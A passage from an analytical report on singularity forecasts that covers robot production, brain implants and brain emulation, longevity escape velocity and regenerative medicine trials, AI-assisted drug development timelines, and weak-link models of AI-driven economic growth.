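The shortage makes no difference for the first five years. After that, the number of robots grows linearly instead of doubling if the supply is fixed, while a growing supply eventually slows the robots' growth to its own rate. In the long run, growth is therefore limited by whichever essential input the robots cannot speed up themselves.

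Reducers probably won't limit robot production. They need precise machining but no clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. Minerals look manageable too, since mining is only about 1 percent of output in Binder's tables. Electricity grows more slowly, taking about four years to double and another two to double again in Binder's model of the transition. Building a factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Binder expects regulation to delay the growth without stopping it, because a country that refused the robots would fall behind neighbours that grew rich by using them.

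Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots human managers and workers could build, leaving out robots that build robots. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so even at a steady 10 million a year, making one robot for each of them would take centuries.

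Price matters as much as quantity. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Brooks, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, does not expect robots to get cheaper the way chips did, because a machine that lifts loads cannot keep shrinking. He allows for perhaps a fourfold fall in price. Chinese makers of four-legged robots already undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent, which is a larger reduction, though a cheap entry-level model may not do the same work. Better hands would raise the price. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators, the parts that produce movement, in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers (gears that slow a motor and increase its torque) a robot needs, or more.

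## Brain interfaces and brain emulation

Writers on the singularity expect neuroscience to connect people to machines, so that people gain from better AI instead of falling behind it. They also expect it to copy brains, either to show engineers how to write intelligent software or to move a particular person into a computer. Kurzweil forecasts both, and expects the first links between brains and remote computers in the 2030s. Kurzweil (2000) earlier said that a scan of his own brain, re-created in a computer in 2035, would act as if it were him.

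The tiny robots that Kurzweil expected to scan the brain from inside did not exist in 2026, and the neuroscientist David Linden has objected that the brain has too little free space for them to move around. Researchers use electrodes and microscopes instead.

### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil based his figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second on the number of connections between neurons. In 2005 he compared it with lower estimates based on parts of the brain. The best known, by Hans Moravec, starts from the part of the retina that processes images, which weighs about 0.02 grams and detects edges and movements about ten million times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion a second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier, so a computer should need roughly 10^14 instructions per second to match it. Ralph Merkle, in *Brain limits*, scaled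 up from the retina by number of nerve cells and got between 10^12 and 10^14.

| Method | Operations per second |
| --- | --- |
| Retina, scaled by nerve cells (Merkle) | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Retina, scaled by weight (Moravec) | 10^14 |
| Locating sounds, scaled by neurons | 10^14 |
| Model of part of the cerebellum, scaled by neurons | 10^15 |
| Every connection, 200 times a second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Every connection, with its internal workings | 10^19 |

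The lower figures are for matching what the brain does, while the highest is for copying the brain itself. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, pointed out that his figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed that efficient programs would instead reproduce what large groups of neurons do together. Kurzweil used about 10^16 for matching human abilities, but allowed up to 10^19 for copying a particular person. A single Nvidia H100 chip can do the work of ten brains by Moravec's figure, but one brain would need ten thousand of these chips by the highest figure.

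Kurzweil thought such errors hardly mattered. If his estimate were a thousand times too low, the singularity would come only about eight years later, and if it were a billion times too low, about 21 years later. These figures hold only if computing improves at an accelerating rate. In his 2024 book, he says that computing per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. At that steady rate, the delays would be 13 and 40 years.

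AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes measuring how fast a brain or computer moves signals along its connections, because moving data can take more resources than calculating with it. Counting calculations may therefore be the wrong way to measure performance.

### The case for merging with AI

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he argues that when humans became much smarter than gorillas and other primates, they pushed them into small corners of the world, and that AI could do the same to people. He wants "symbiosis" with AI to prevent this. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes medical uses as a step toward this symbiosis.

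Musk sees the slowness of human communication as the obstacle. People communicate at a few bits per second, while AI can communicate at terabits per second, so he told an audience in 2024 that for AI, talking to people would be "like talking to a tree" (Fortune, 2024).

In 2017, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different reason for merging with AI. He argued in *The Merge* that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so everyone should want a single team whose members care about one another. He thought a merger was "probably our best-case scenario" and that it had already begun, since people take instructions from their phones and social media affects how they feel. It might involve electrodes in the brain, or just close friendships with chatbots. This definition is so broad that almost any future in which people use AI heavily would count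 as a merger.

Both men have since put the idea more strongly. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that they see merging as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. Both also have money or reputation invested in the idea. In January 2026 OpenAI joined a funding round of about $250 million for Merge Labs, an interface company that Altman co-founded, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) makes the milder case that interfaces will give people a more natural way to use AI.

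Musk's own numbers weaken his argument. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he guesses that implants might carry a megabit per second in five years. A megabit is a millionth of a terabit, so the AI would still spend nearly all its time waiting. A faster connection also wouldn't speed up thinking, which takes up most of the time when someone dictates a difficult letter.

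Control is a harder problem. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a merged mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when people first connect to it, and millions of times by 2045. The brain would then supply less than 0.1% of the total at first and about 0.0001% later. Kurzweil regards the whole system as the person, so he doesn't see this as the artificial part overruling the person. But if the artificial part can form aims of its own, merging only moves Altman's conflict inside one person. Safety would then depend on giving the AI the right aims, the problem merging was meant to avoid.

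### From electrode to command

Neurons communicate with brief electrical pulses, and an electrode close to a neuron can pick them up. An implant amplifies the signal, filters out noise and counts the pulses. Software called a decoder then turns the counts into a command.

Suppose a neuron in the motor cortex, which directs movement, fires 20 times a second while the user rests, 35 times when she tries to move her hand to the right and 5 times when she tries to move it to the left. A decoder could set a cursor's speed with a simple rule:

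speed to the right = (firing rate − 20) / 15

A rate of 35 gives full speed to the right, and a rate of 5 gives full speed to the left.

Developers want more electrodes because the cursor has to respond quickly, and one neuron's signal is too unreliable over such a short time. In 50 milliseconds, this neuron fires once on average at rest and 1.75 times during an attempted move to the right, a difference easily obscured by random variation. A hundred similar neurons would together fire about 100 times at rest and 175 times during the move, with random variation of only about 10 to 13.

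Real neurons respond to different directions, so the decoder gives each neuron a different weight. It learns the weights while the user tries to follow a target on a screen. Speech decoders work similarly, but they estimate which sound the user is trying to make. A language model then turns these estimates into the most likely words.

### What people with implants can do

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a surgeon removed a circle of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. Before the operation, he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. The implant sends its signals wirelessly, and he can now move a cursor and play chess by thinking about it. Vance exaggerates in writing of AI "fused right into his brain",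 because the implant replaces a mouse and Arbaugh uses AI much as anyone else does.

Within weeks of the surgery, some of the threads had pulled out of his brain, and his control of the cursor got worse. Neuralink restored it by changing how its software read the remaining electrodes. The company later put his best result at about 8 bits per second, while its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. To reach Musk's megabit per second within five years, the rate would have to double every three and a half months.

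By November 2026, Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants. That month, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application for approval. People with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling movement, may be eligible. The company has not said how many people will take part or when the trial will end, and the implant is still experimental.

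Other groups have restored speech. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, describes people communicating at home at speeds approaching natural conversation. Two earlier trials show the trade-off between speed and accuracy. In 2023 a team at Stanford University decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation, but got about one word in four wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, got 97.5 percent of a man's words right at about 32 words a minute.

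These devices matter a great deal to people who cannot speak or move, but none of these results beats what a healthy person can do with a voice or a mouse. In August 2024 Musk said that within a year or two someone with an implant would outperform a professional gamer, because the signal would not have to travel to the hand. Two years later, Neuralink had not begun its pivotal trial.

Healthy people are unlikely to accept brain surgery to move a cursor more slowly than they could with a mouse, so some companies are trying to read the brain from outside the skull. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that thought will be the main way people talk to AI within a couple of years. In her example, set in 2027, a headband records her brain activity while she looks at charts, and a model turns her vague confusion into written instructions for an AI agent. She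 calls this optimistic but highly plausible.

Sensors outside the skull cannot pick out individual neurons, so the model has to predict much of the message from what she is likely to say. That may be good enough for asking an agent to relabel a chart. But the more of the message the model predicts, the less of it comes from her brain, and the less the device connects her to the machine.

### Copying a brain

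Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a brain that behaves as the original would, for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts this with mere imitation, using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model might copy the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it did not.

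The work has four steps, all of which researchers have attempted in small animals:

1. **Scan.** They preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. **Trace.** AI software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
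3. **Model.** Researchers give every neuron and connection an equation. In the simplest kind, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold.
4. **Run.** They start the model, preferably in a simulated body, and compare it with a living animal.

Kurzweil described the first step in 2001 as the most accessible way to copy a brain. He was right about the method, but the later steps have been slow. Researchers published images of a whole adult fruit fly brain in 2018 but did not publish the finished map until 2024. Models built on the fly's wiring have since correctly predicted how some of its neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. In 2025 another team mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord.

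The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, whose map was published in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and 523 million connections, but people have checked the mapping of only a small fraction of the neurons. A similar piece of human cortex contains about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked 104 of its neurons.

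| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Wiring mapped | Full map at $100 a neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | all, in 1986 | $30,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | all, in 2024 | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 0.2 percent | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | less than a millionth | $8.6 trillion |

The fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, and its wiring map came 38 years after the worm's. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. If the number of neurons mapped kept multiplying at the same rate, researchers would finish mapping a mouse brain in the early 2060s and a human brain shortly after 2100.

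Two maps are too few to establish a trend, and progress could speed up or slow down. The $100 per neuron comes from recent work on young zebrafish, while the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron. Mammals' neurons should cost more to map because they are larger and more tangled. On the other hand, AI has recently cut some tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, and newer microscopes can image a whole mouse brain far faster, though not yet sharply enough. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

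Storage is another obstacle. A full scan of a human brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or more than two billion terabytes. The best compression methods shrink such data up to 128-fold, which would still leave at least 16 million terabytes.

Running the model is probably the easiest step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need about 10^14 operations per second, which one modern chip can perform, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which is several times what one chip can hold. With the same allowance per neuron, a human brain would need between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 operations per second, close to Kurzweil's estimate from counting connections, and the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips. Large AI companies own far more chips than that. Passing signals between the chips fast enough would be harder, which supports AI Impacts' case for measuring communication.

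Researchers have run simulated neural networks nearly the size of a human brain on large computers, but with simplified neurons and without a real human wiring map. These simulations showed that computers can handle networks of that size, but they did not reproduce a human brain.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A wiring map shows that two neurons connect, but it may not show how strongly one affects the other. That depends partly on the proteins at the connection and on chemicals that drift through the tissue and change how whole groups of neurons behave. Electron microscopes reveal very little of this. Dettmers (2015) argued that proteins inside neurons also process information, even when the neurons do not fire, and that neurons switch genes on and off as part of their normal function. He thought this raised the computing needed to match a brain by many orders of magnitude and made a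 singularity unlikely this century.

The worm C. elegans is good evidence that a wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had the map for 40 years, yet the best models still reproduce only some of its basic behaviour. But fairly simple models built on the fruit fly's wiring correctly predict how several of its circuits behave. Wiring probably determines much about fixed responses such as grooming. There is much less reason to think that it determines what an animal has learned or what mood it is in, which matter most for copying a person.

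Emulation researchers accept that chemistry may matter but think experiments can show how much chemical detail a model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording a small animal's brain activity, stimulating its neurons to see what each one affects, and then mapping the wiring and molecules of the same animal. If a model works without a chemical, researchers can leave it out when they move to larger brains. Expansion microscopy could help because it swells the tissue until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and it also labels proteins.

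This is a sensible plan for worms and flies, but nobody has recorded every pulse from even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings in young zebrafish cover about 80 percent of the brain but are too slow to catch every pulse. The best in mice cover about one percent of the neurons. Physical limits may prevent complete recordings in mammals, in which case researchers would have to work out what a human neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules alone. They do not yet know how to do that even in a worm.

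Kurzweil argued instead that most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive and has little to do with processing information, so engineers can copy what a brain region does and ignore the rest. This view is reasonable for building intelligent machines but less reassuring for someone who hopes to live on in a computer, because a copied region could function perfectly and still lack that person's memories.

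### AI without a brain model

In 2005 Kurzweil expected software with the brain's abilities by about 2030, largely from research on the brain. AI developers have advanced without that research. Artificial neural networks borrow a general idea from biology, but developers did not need a connectome to build them. Dettmers's objection therefore gives little reason to expect capable AI later, even if he is right about cells.

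This separates two forecasts that Kurzweil had linked. His date for human-level AI no longer depends on neuroscience, so it could be about right even though he expected a different route. The merger of humans and machines still depends on neuroscience, but AI research hasn't provided the help he expected. Engineers who built AI by copying the brain would also have learned where to connect a machine to it, while today's AI developers have learned almost nothing about that.

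The order matters most for Musk's version, in which merging with AI is a defence against superintelligence and so has to work before superintelligence arrives. In 2026, AI was helping to prove famous theorems, while brain implants were letting people move cursors. AI can help researchers trace neurons and decode signals faster, but it cannot shorten a five-year safety check on a patient.

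## Regenerative medicine and longer lives

Kurzweil's health book advised people who hope to see the singularity that their first task is to stay alive until it comes. The essay *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* describes this plan as synchronizing one's own lifetime with the progress of the world. Kurzweil takes numerous pills because each extra year of life makes him more likely to benefit from the next advance.

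### Longevity escape velocity

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey set a threshold for this plan, *longevity escape velocity*, at which medicine adds more than one year to remaining life expectancy each calendar year. A 60-year-old woman could then expect to have more years left at 61 than she had at 60.

De Grey's idea does not require a complete cure for ageing. If the first treatments gave 60-year-olds another 20 years, researchers would have 20 years to develop better ones for the same people. For this reason, de Grey (2004) sided in *Escape Velocity* with the bioethicist Leon Kass, an opponent of life extension, after Kass debated the biologist David Sinclair on the radio. Sinclair had tried to calm Kass's fears of limitless lives by suggesting that medicine could lengthen life only modestly, perhaps by 30 percent. Kass replied that modest successes in science often lead to much larger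 ones.

Escape velocity would not make anyone immortal. If a person's yearly risk of death stayed at 1 percent, roughly the risk at age 60 in a rich country, that person would still have a 50 percent chance of dying within 69 years.

In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, a threshold known as longevity escape velocity. US life expectancy rose by less than two years over that decade. In 2024 he told interviewers that he expected escape velocity in the early 2030s.

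In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists the expected results, which include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei also thought life expectancy could double to 150, because it almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75 (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*). He was very sceptical, however, that AI could fit a century of progress into one year.

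### What forty extra years would take

Amodei concedes that the last doubling of life expectancy came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially of children. Doubling it again is much harder, because a child saved from diphtheria may live another 70 years, while a man of 80 cured of cancer will probably die of something else within ten years.

From about the age of 30, a person's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If doctors could halve death rates at every age, a 58-year-old would have the risk that a 50-year-old has today, and people would live about eight years longer. Cutting death rates by a factor of F adds about 8 × log₂(F) years of life, so adding 40 years would require halving death rates five times, which is a 32-fold cut.

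The last column below assumes that death rates fall by 2 percent a year, close to the recent pace in the longest-lived countries.

| Extra years of life | Cut in death rates at every age | Time needed at 2 percent a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2-fold | 34 years |
| 16 | 4-fold | 69 years |
| 24 | 8-fold | 103 years |
| 40 | 32-fold | 172 years |
| 75 (Amodei's 150) | about 660-fold | 322 years |

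Reaching escape velocity would require death rates to fall by more than 8.3 percent every year, enough to cancel the rise in each person's risk of dying as they age. Curing single diseases will not sustain that decline for long. If cancer causes a quarter of deaths at every age, a perfect cure would leave three-quarters of the risk and add only about 3.3 years of life.

Slowing ageing would extend life much more than halving death rates. Suppose a treatment halved the pace of ageing, so that the risk of death was unchanged at 30 but then doubled every 16 years instead of every eight. Someone who would have died at 80 would typically live to about 114, a gain of about 34 years, whereas halving death rates would add only eight. This difference is why believers in radical life extension concentrate on ageing.

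US life expectancy has risen from about 45 in 1900 to a little over 77 now, according to *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a 2022 review. The review reports that annual growth in life expectancy has slowed from about 0.3 percent fifty years ago to about 0.05 percent, and concludes that the average may take more than 200 years to reach 100. At a steady 0.05 percent, it would take more than 500 years. Drug overdoses and Covid-19 probably make the slowdown look worse than it is, but even 0.3 percent growth adds less than three months to life expectancy each year.

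### Replacing damaged cells

Regenerative medicine tries to restore tissue that the body cannot restore by itself. One approach is to grow new cells outside the body. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could return an adult mouse cell to a state like that of an early embryo, and a year later he did the same with human cells. These *induced pluripotent stem cells*, or iPS cells, can turn into any kind of cell in the body. To make a treatment from them, researchers go through five steps:

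1. They take blood or skin cells from the patient or a donor and switch on the reprogramming genes.
2. They grow the resulting stem cells in large numbers and check them for dangerous mutations.
3. They add a sequence of chemical signals that turns the stem cells into the type they need, such as young nerve cells.
4. They remove any leftover stem cells, which could form tumours.
5. A surgeon implants the new cells. If these came from a donor, the patient usually takes drugs to prevent rejection.

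In early 2026 Japan conditionally approved the first two products made from iPS cells, Amchepry for Parkinson's disease and ReHeart for heart failure caused by blocked arteries. Their makers can sell them for up to seven years while they collect the evidence needed for full approval.

The evidence so far is thin. In Kyoto University's Parkinson's trial, surgeons implanted cells in the brains of seven patients. Two years later, movement scores measured off medication had improved in four of the six patients assessed, and none of the seven had suffered a serious side effect. Brain scans also suggested that the implanted cells were making dopamine, the chemical that people with Parkinson's lack. But the trial had no control group, and people with Parkinson's often improve after sham treatments. The ReHeart trial, in which surgeons placed sheets of heart muscle cells on the heart, was also small,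 with eight patients.

The clearest success used cells from an embryo, which need no reprogramming. The company Vertex grew them into insulin-producing cells and gave a full dose to 12 people with type 1 diabetes. A year later, 10 no longer needed to inject insulin.

Cell replacement works best where any healthy cell of the right type will do. An insulin-producing cell only has to sense sugar and release insulin. But a new neuron in the cortex would lack the connections of the one it replaced, and memories that depended on those connections might be lost.

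### Making old cells act younger

*Partial reprogramming* keeps the patient's own cells. Doctors briefly switch on some of Yamanaka's genes inside the body, hoping to return old cells to a younger state without changing their type.

The theory is that old cells still have the right genes but use them badly. Chemical marks on DNA help determine which genes are active, and these epigenetic marks change with age, disease and injury. Sinclair, who doubted radical life extension in 2004, now thinks that ageing comes largely from losing the information in these marks rather than from irreversible damage. Life Biosciences (2026), which he co-founded, announced in June that it had treated the first person in a trial of partial reprogramming.

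The treatment, ER-100, is for two diseases of the optic nerve: glaucoma, and NAION, in which poor blood supply causes sudden loss of sight. It works as follows:

1. A doctor injects harmless viruses into one eye. They carry three of the four Yamanaka genes, known as OSK, into cells of the retina, along with a gene for a protein that controls them.
2. The patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, every day for eight weeks. The drug activates the control protein, which switches on the OSK genes.
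3. The proteins made from these genes change the cells' epigenetic marks, ideally to a younger pattern.
4. The patient stops taking the antibiotic and the genes switch off.

Life Biosciences leaves out the fourth gene, c-Myc, because it promotes cell division and can cause cancer. The treatment is meant for surviving cells that no longer work properly, and it cannot bring back dead cells.

The company presented its first results in October 2026. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that two of the three people treated had early signs of better vision. All three had glaucoma and received the lowest dose. After 56 days nobody had suffered a serious side effect, and the company attributed the milder ones to the injection, the steroids that patients took to prevent inflammation, or existing conditions (Лищук, 2026, *Эпигенетическое восстановление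 нейронов сетчатки выполнили первым пациентам с глаукомой*).

The signs of better vision come from a test in which the patient stares straight ahead and presses a button whenever a faint light appears. In each of the two patients, at least 28 percent of the tested points improved by more than 4 decibels. On a common 54-point version of the test, 28 percent would be about 15 points. An improvement of 4 decibels means seeing a light about 2.5 times dimmer than before.

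This is weak evidence that the treatment works. People get better at the test with practice, and damaged points can vary by more than 4 decibels from one visit to the next. Because the trial has no control group, it can't show how much of the gain comes from practice or normal variation. As DeepTech's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) points out, the company has not published the patients' full visual-field maps, the average change across the field, or their scores on an eye chart. Without the average, nobody outside the company can tell whether other points got worse.

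The trial will treat at most 18 people, 12 with glaucoma and six with NAION, and the next glaucoma patients will get three times the dose. The main part should finish in 2027, with follow-up until 2032. The first question is whether the gains last after patients stop taking the antibiotic.

Some scientists thought the trial was premature. 虎嗅网's *全球首例人体内细胞重编程抗衰老疗法开始临床试验，治疗青光眼* (2026) reports criticism that the company had not published peer-reviewed results in monkeys, and concern that the genes might stay slightly active even without the drug. Matt Kaeberlein, who co-founded a longevity medicine company, says in Ledford's *World-first* (2026) that the potential for catastrophic side effects is high, though he thinks the eye is a sensible place to start.

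The danger would be much greater in a treatment for the whole body. Suppose that reprogramming pushed one cell in a billion into a cancerous state. A retina has about a million of the nerve cells that ER-100 targets, so most patients would have no cancerous cells among them. A treatment that reached a trillion cells would produce about a thousand cancerous ones. The cancer-cell biologist A. M. Shorrocks, who co-wrote *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, doubts that anyone could strike the right balance in all adult cells. Life Biosciences says it isn't currently attempting whole-body rejuvenation.

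Animal results are encouraging but can be misleading when reported as headline figures. In a study by the company Rejuvenate Bio, very old mice (124 weeks) given the OSK genes lived another 18.5 weeks on average, compared with about 9 weeks for untreated mice. The treatment increased their remaining life by 109 percent, but their total lifespan by only about 7 percent.

### Faster discovery and slower proof

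AI may find treatments much faster than doctors can test them. For example, AI helped choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease scars the lungs until the patient cannot get enough oxygen. Rentosertib blocks TNIK, a protein that Insilico Medicine's software identified as a cause of the scarring.

| Stage | Dates |
| --- | --- |
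| Choosing the target and designing the drug | 2019 to early 2021 |
| Animal tests and first safety trials in people | 2021 to early 2023 |
| Phase 2a trial, 71 patients treated for 12 weeks | 2023 to late 2024 |
| Preparing the final trial | late 2024 to September 2026 |
| Phase 3 trial and official review | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030 (estimate) |

In the Phase 2a trial, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while the 17 on a placebo lost 20. The groups were too small and the trial too short to show that the drug slows the disease for long. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced a larger trial in July, and doctors gave the first patient a dose in September. Insilico Medicine (2026) calls it the world's first Phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI.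 According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and researchers will compare how fast the two groups lose lung capacity. Finding the patients, treating the last of them for a year, analysing the results and getting through official review will probably take three to four years, even if all goes well.

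Going from target to approval would then take ten or eleven years, including the 18 months or so spent on design. Even if AI had designed the drug instantly, patients would still wait about nine years. AI could help more by choosing drugs that work, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

Only some of this waiting is biologically necessary. Nearly two years passed between the Phase 2a results and the first Phase 3 dose, and better planning, faster recruitment and earlier funding might have saved much of that time. But measuring a year's decline in lung capacity takes a year, unless researchers rely on an earlier sign that predicts it.

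Amodei answers in his essay that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that excellent drugs move faster. The statistics support him. A hypothetical trial could enroll people aged 70, whose yearly risk of death is about 2 percent, and give half of them the treatment. If the treatment halved death rates, researchers would need to see about 65 deaths for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, which would take about two years with 2,000 people. If it cut death rates by only 8.3 percent, worth about one extra year of life, they would need about 4,200 deaths, which would take more than eight years with 20,000 people.

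A trial in old people could quickly show that a treatment works if its effect is very large. Even then, a two-year trial could not show that the treatment would stay safe and effective for the forty years a younger person might take it.

Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable marker of human ageing, so that researchers don't have to wait for people to die. Some existing tests estimate age from epigenetic marks, but they are poor at judging partial reprogramming because the treatment changes those marks directly, so a cell could score as younger without working any better. Pete Williams, a neurobiologist, told Ledford that successful treatment of the eye would not show whether the treated cells are truly younger.

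These delays make Kurzweil's date of the early 2030s very unlikely. Death rates across the population would have to be falling by more than 8.3 percent a year by then, and none of the treatments described here is designed to have an effect close to that large. Amodei's compressed century is more plausible for discoveries than for lifespans, because AI could supply hundreds of promising treatments at once, but each would still need clinical trials.

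### The case against radical life extension this century

In October 2024, S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing populations at the University of Illinois Chicago, and three colleagues published the best-known recent case against radical life extension. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived people, and in Hong Kong and the United States. They defined life extension as "radical" if life expectancy rose by three years a decade, a much slower rise than escape velocity requires.

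Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by about 6.5 years over the whole period, but the rise slowed almost everywhere. Olshansky and his colleagues concluded that no more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100, and that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow ageing. Their data end before the pandemic, so Covid-19 does not explain the slowdown.

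Olshansky has been too pessimistic before. In 1990 he and two colleagues thought it highly unlikely that life expectancy would exceed 85, but Japanese women's life expectancy has since passed 87. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that the highest national life expectancy had risen by about 2.5 years a decade for 160 years, passing one predicted limit after another. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust exact limits. But even if that pace had never slowed, it would be only a quarter of what escape velocity requires.

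Another reply is that past trends are a poor guide to treatments that nobody has tried. Blagosklonny (2021) argues in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that doctors have so far treated diseases one at a time, whereas drugs, diet and genetic changes can delay many age-related diseases together in animals and extend their maximum lifespan. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* gives the example of a worm whose lifespan nearly doubled when researchers silenced a single gene. But gains in mice have been smaller, and people already live a long time for their size.

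*Extending maximal human lifespan*, a chapter from Israel's Weizmann Institute, helps explain what such a treatment would have to do. In its model, "houses" produce damage, "trucks" remove it, and a person dies when too much builds up. The number of houses grows with age, but the trucks have limited capacity. The chapter concludes that maximum lifespan will rise only if the body builds houses more slowly or the trucks work faster. Evolution has made houses form about ten million times more slowly in humans than in yeast, so lifespan can change a great deal. However, humans may be close to the natural limit for a primate.

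The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Olshansky's conclusion allows for treatments that slow ageing, and he supports research to find them. But his data rule out people reaching 150 if the present trend continues, as the mortality arithmetic also suggests. No trial has shown that a drug or gene therapy slows human ageing, so it is still unknown whether one can. Far more people now reach 100, but nobody is verified to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

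## From faster research to economic growth

AI can speed up discovery in medicine, but patients still have to wait for trials. The rest of the economy also has slow steps, which largely determine whether capable machines lead to rapid social change. Companies have to turn what AI can do into products, people have to use those products, and the gains have to be large enough to change what people earn and how they spend their days.

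Economists mostly track this through gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. It is an imperfect measure. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that better health could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth. But if AI took over most work within a few years, the change would show up in GDP.

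US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet. The Stanford economist Chad Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, suggests that because ideas get harder to find, each great invention may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could do the same. He still expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five.

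### Weak links

Suppose a town has 100 workers who design and build houses. Each house takes one month of a worker's time to design and nine months to build, so the town finishes ten houses a month. AI then makes design a thousand times faster. If the designers retrain as builders, the town finishes about 11 houses a month, and if they can't, it still finishes ten. Making design a million times faster would add almost nothing. But if robots also made building a thousand times faster, the same workers could finish 10,000 houses a month.

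Jones calls the slow tasks *weak links*. The idea goes back to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but the user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

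Weak links also affect spending. Once design costs almost nothing, the town spends nearly all its money on building. According to Jones, computers' share of US GDP similarly fell from about 3 percent to 2 percent over 25 years because their prices fell faster than their use grew.

The town needs exactly one design for each house, but in a real economy people can partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. Economists measure how easily they can do this by the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

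(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to different values of s and σ.

| Share of the economy with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third (half of all labour) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95 percent | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
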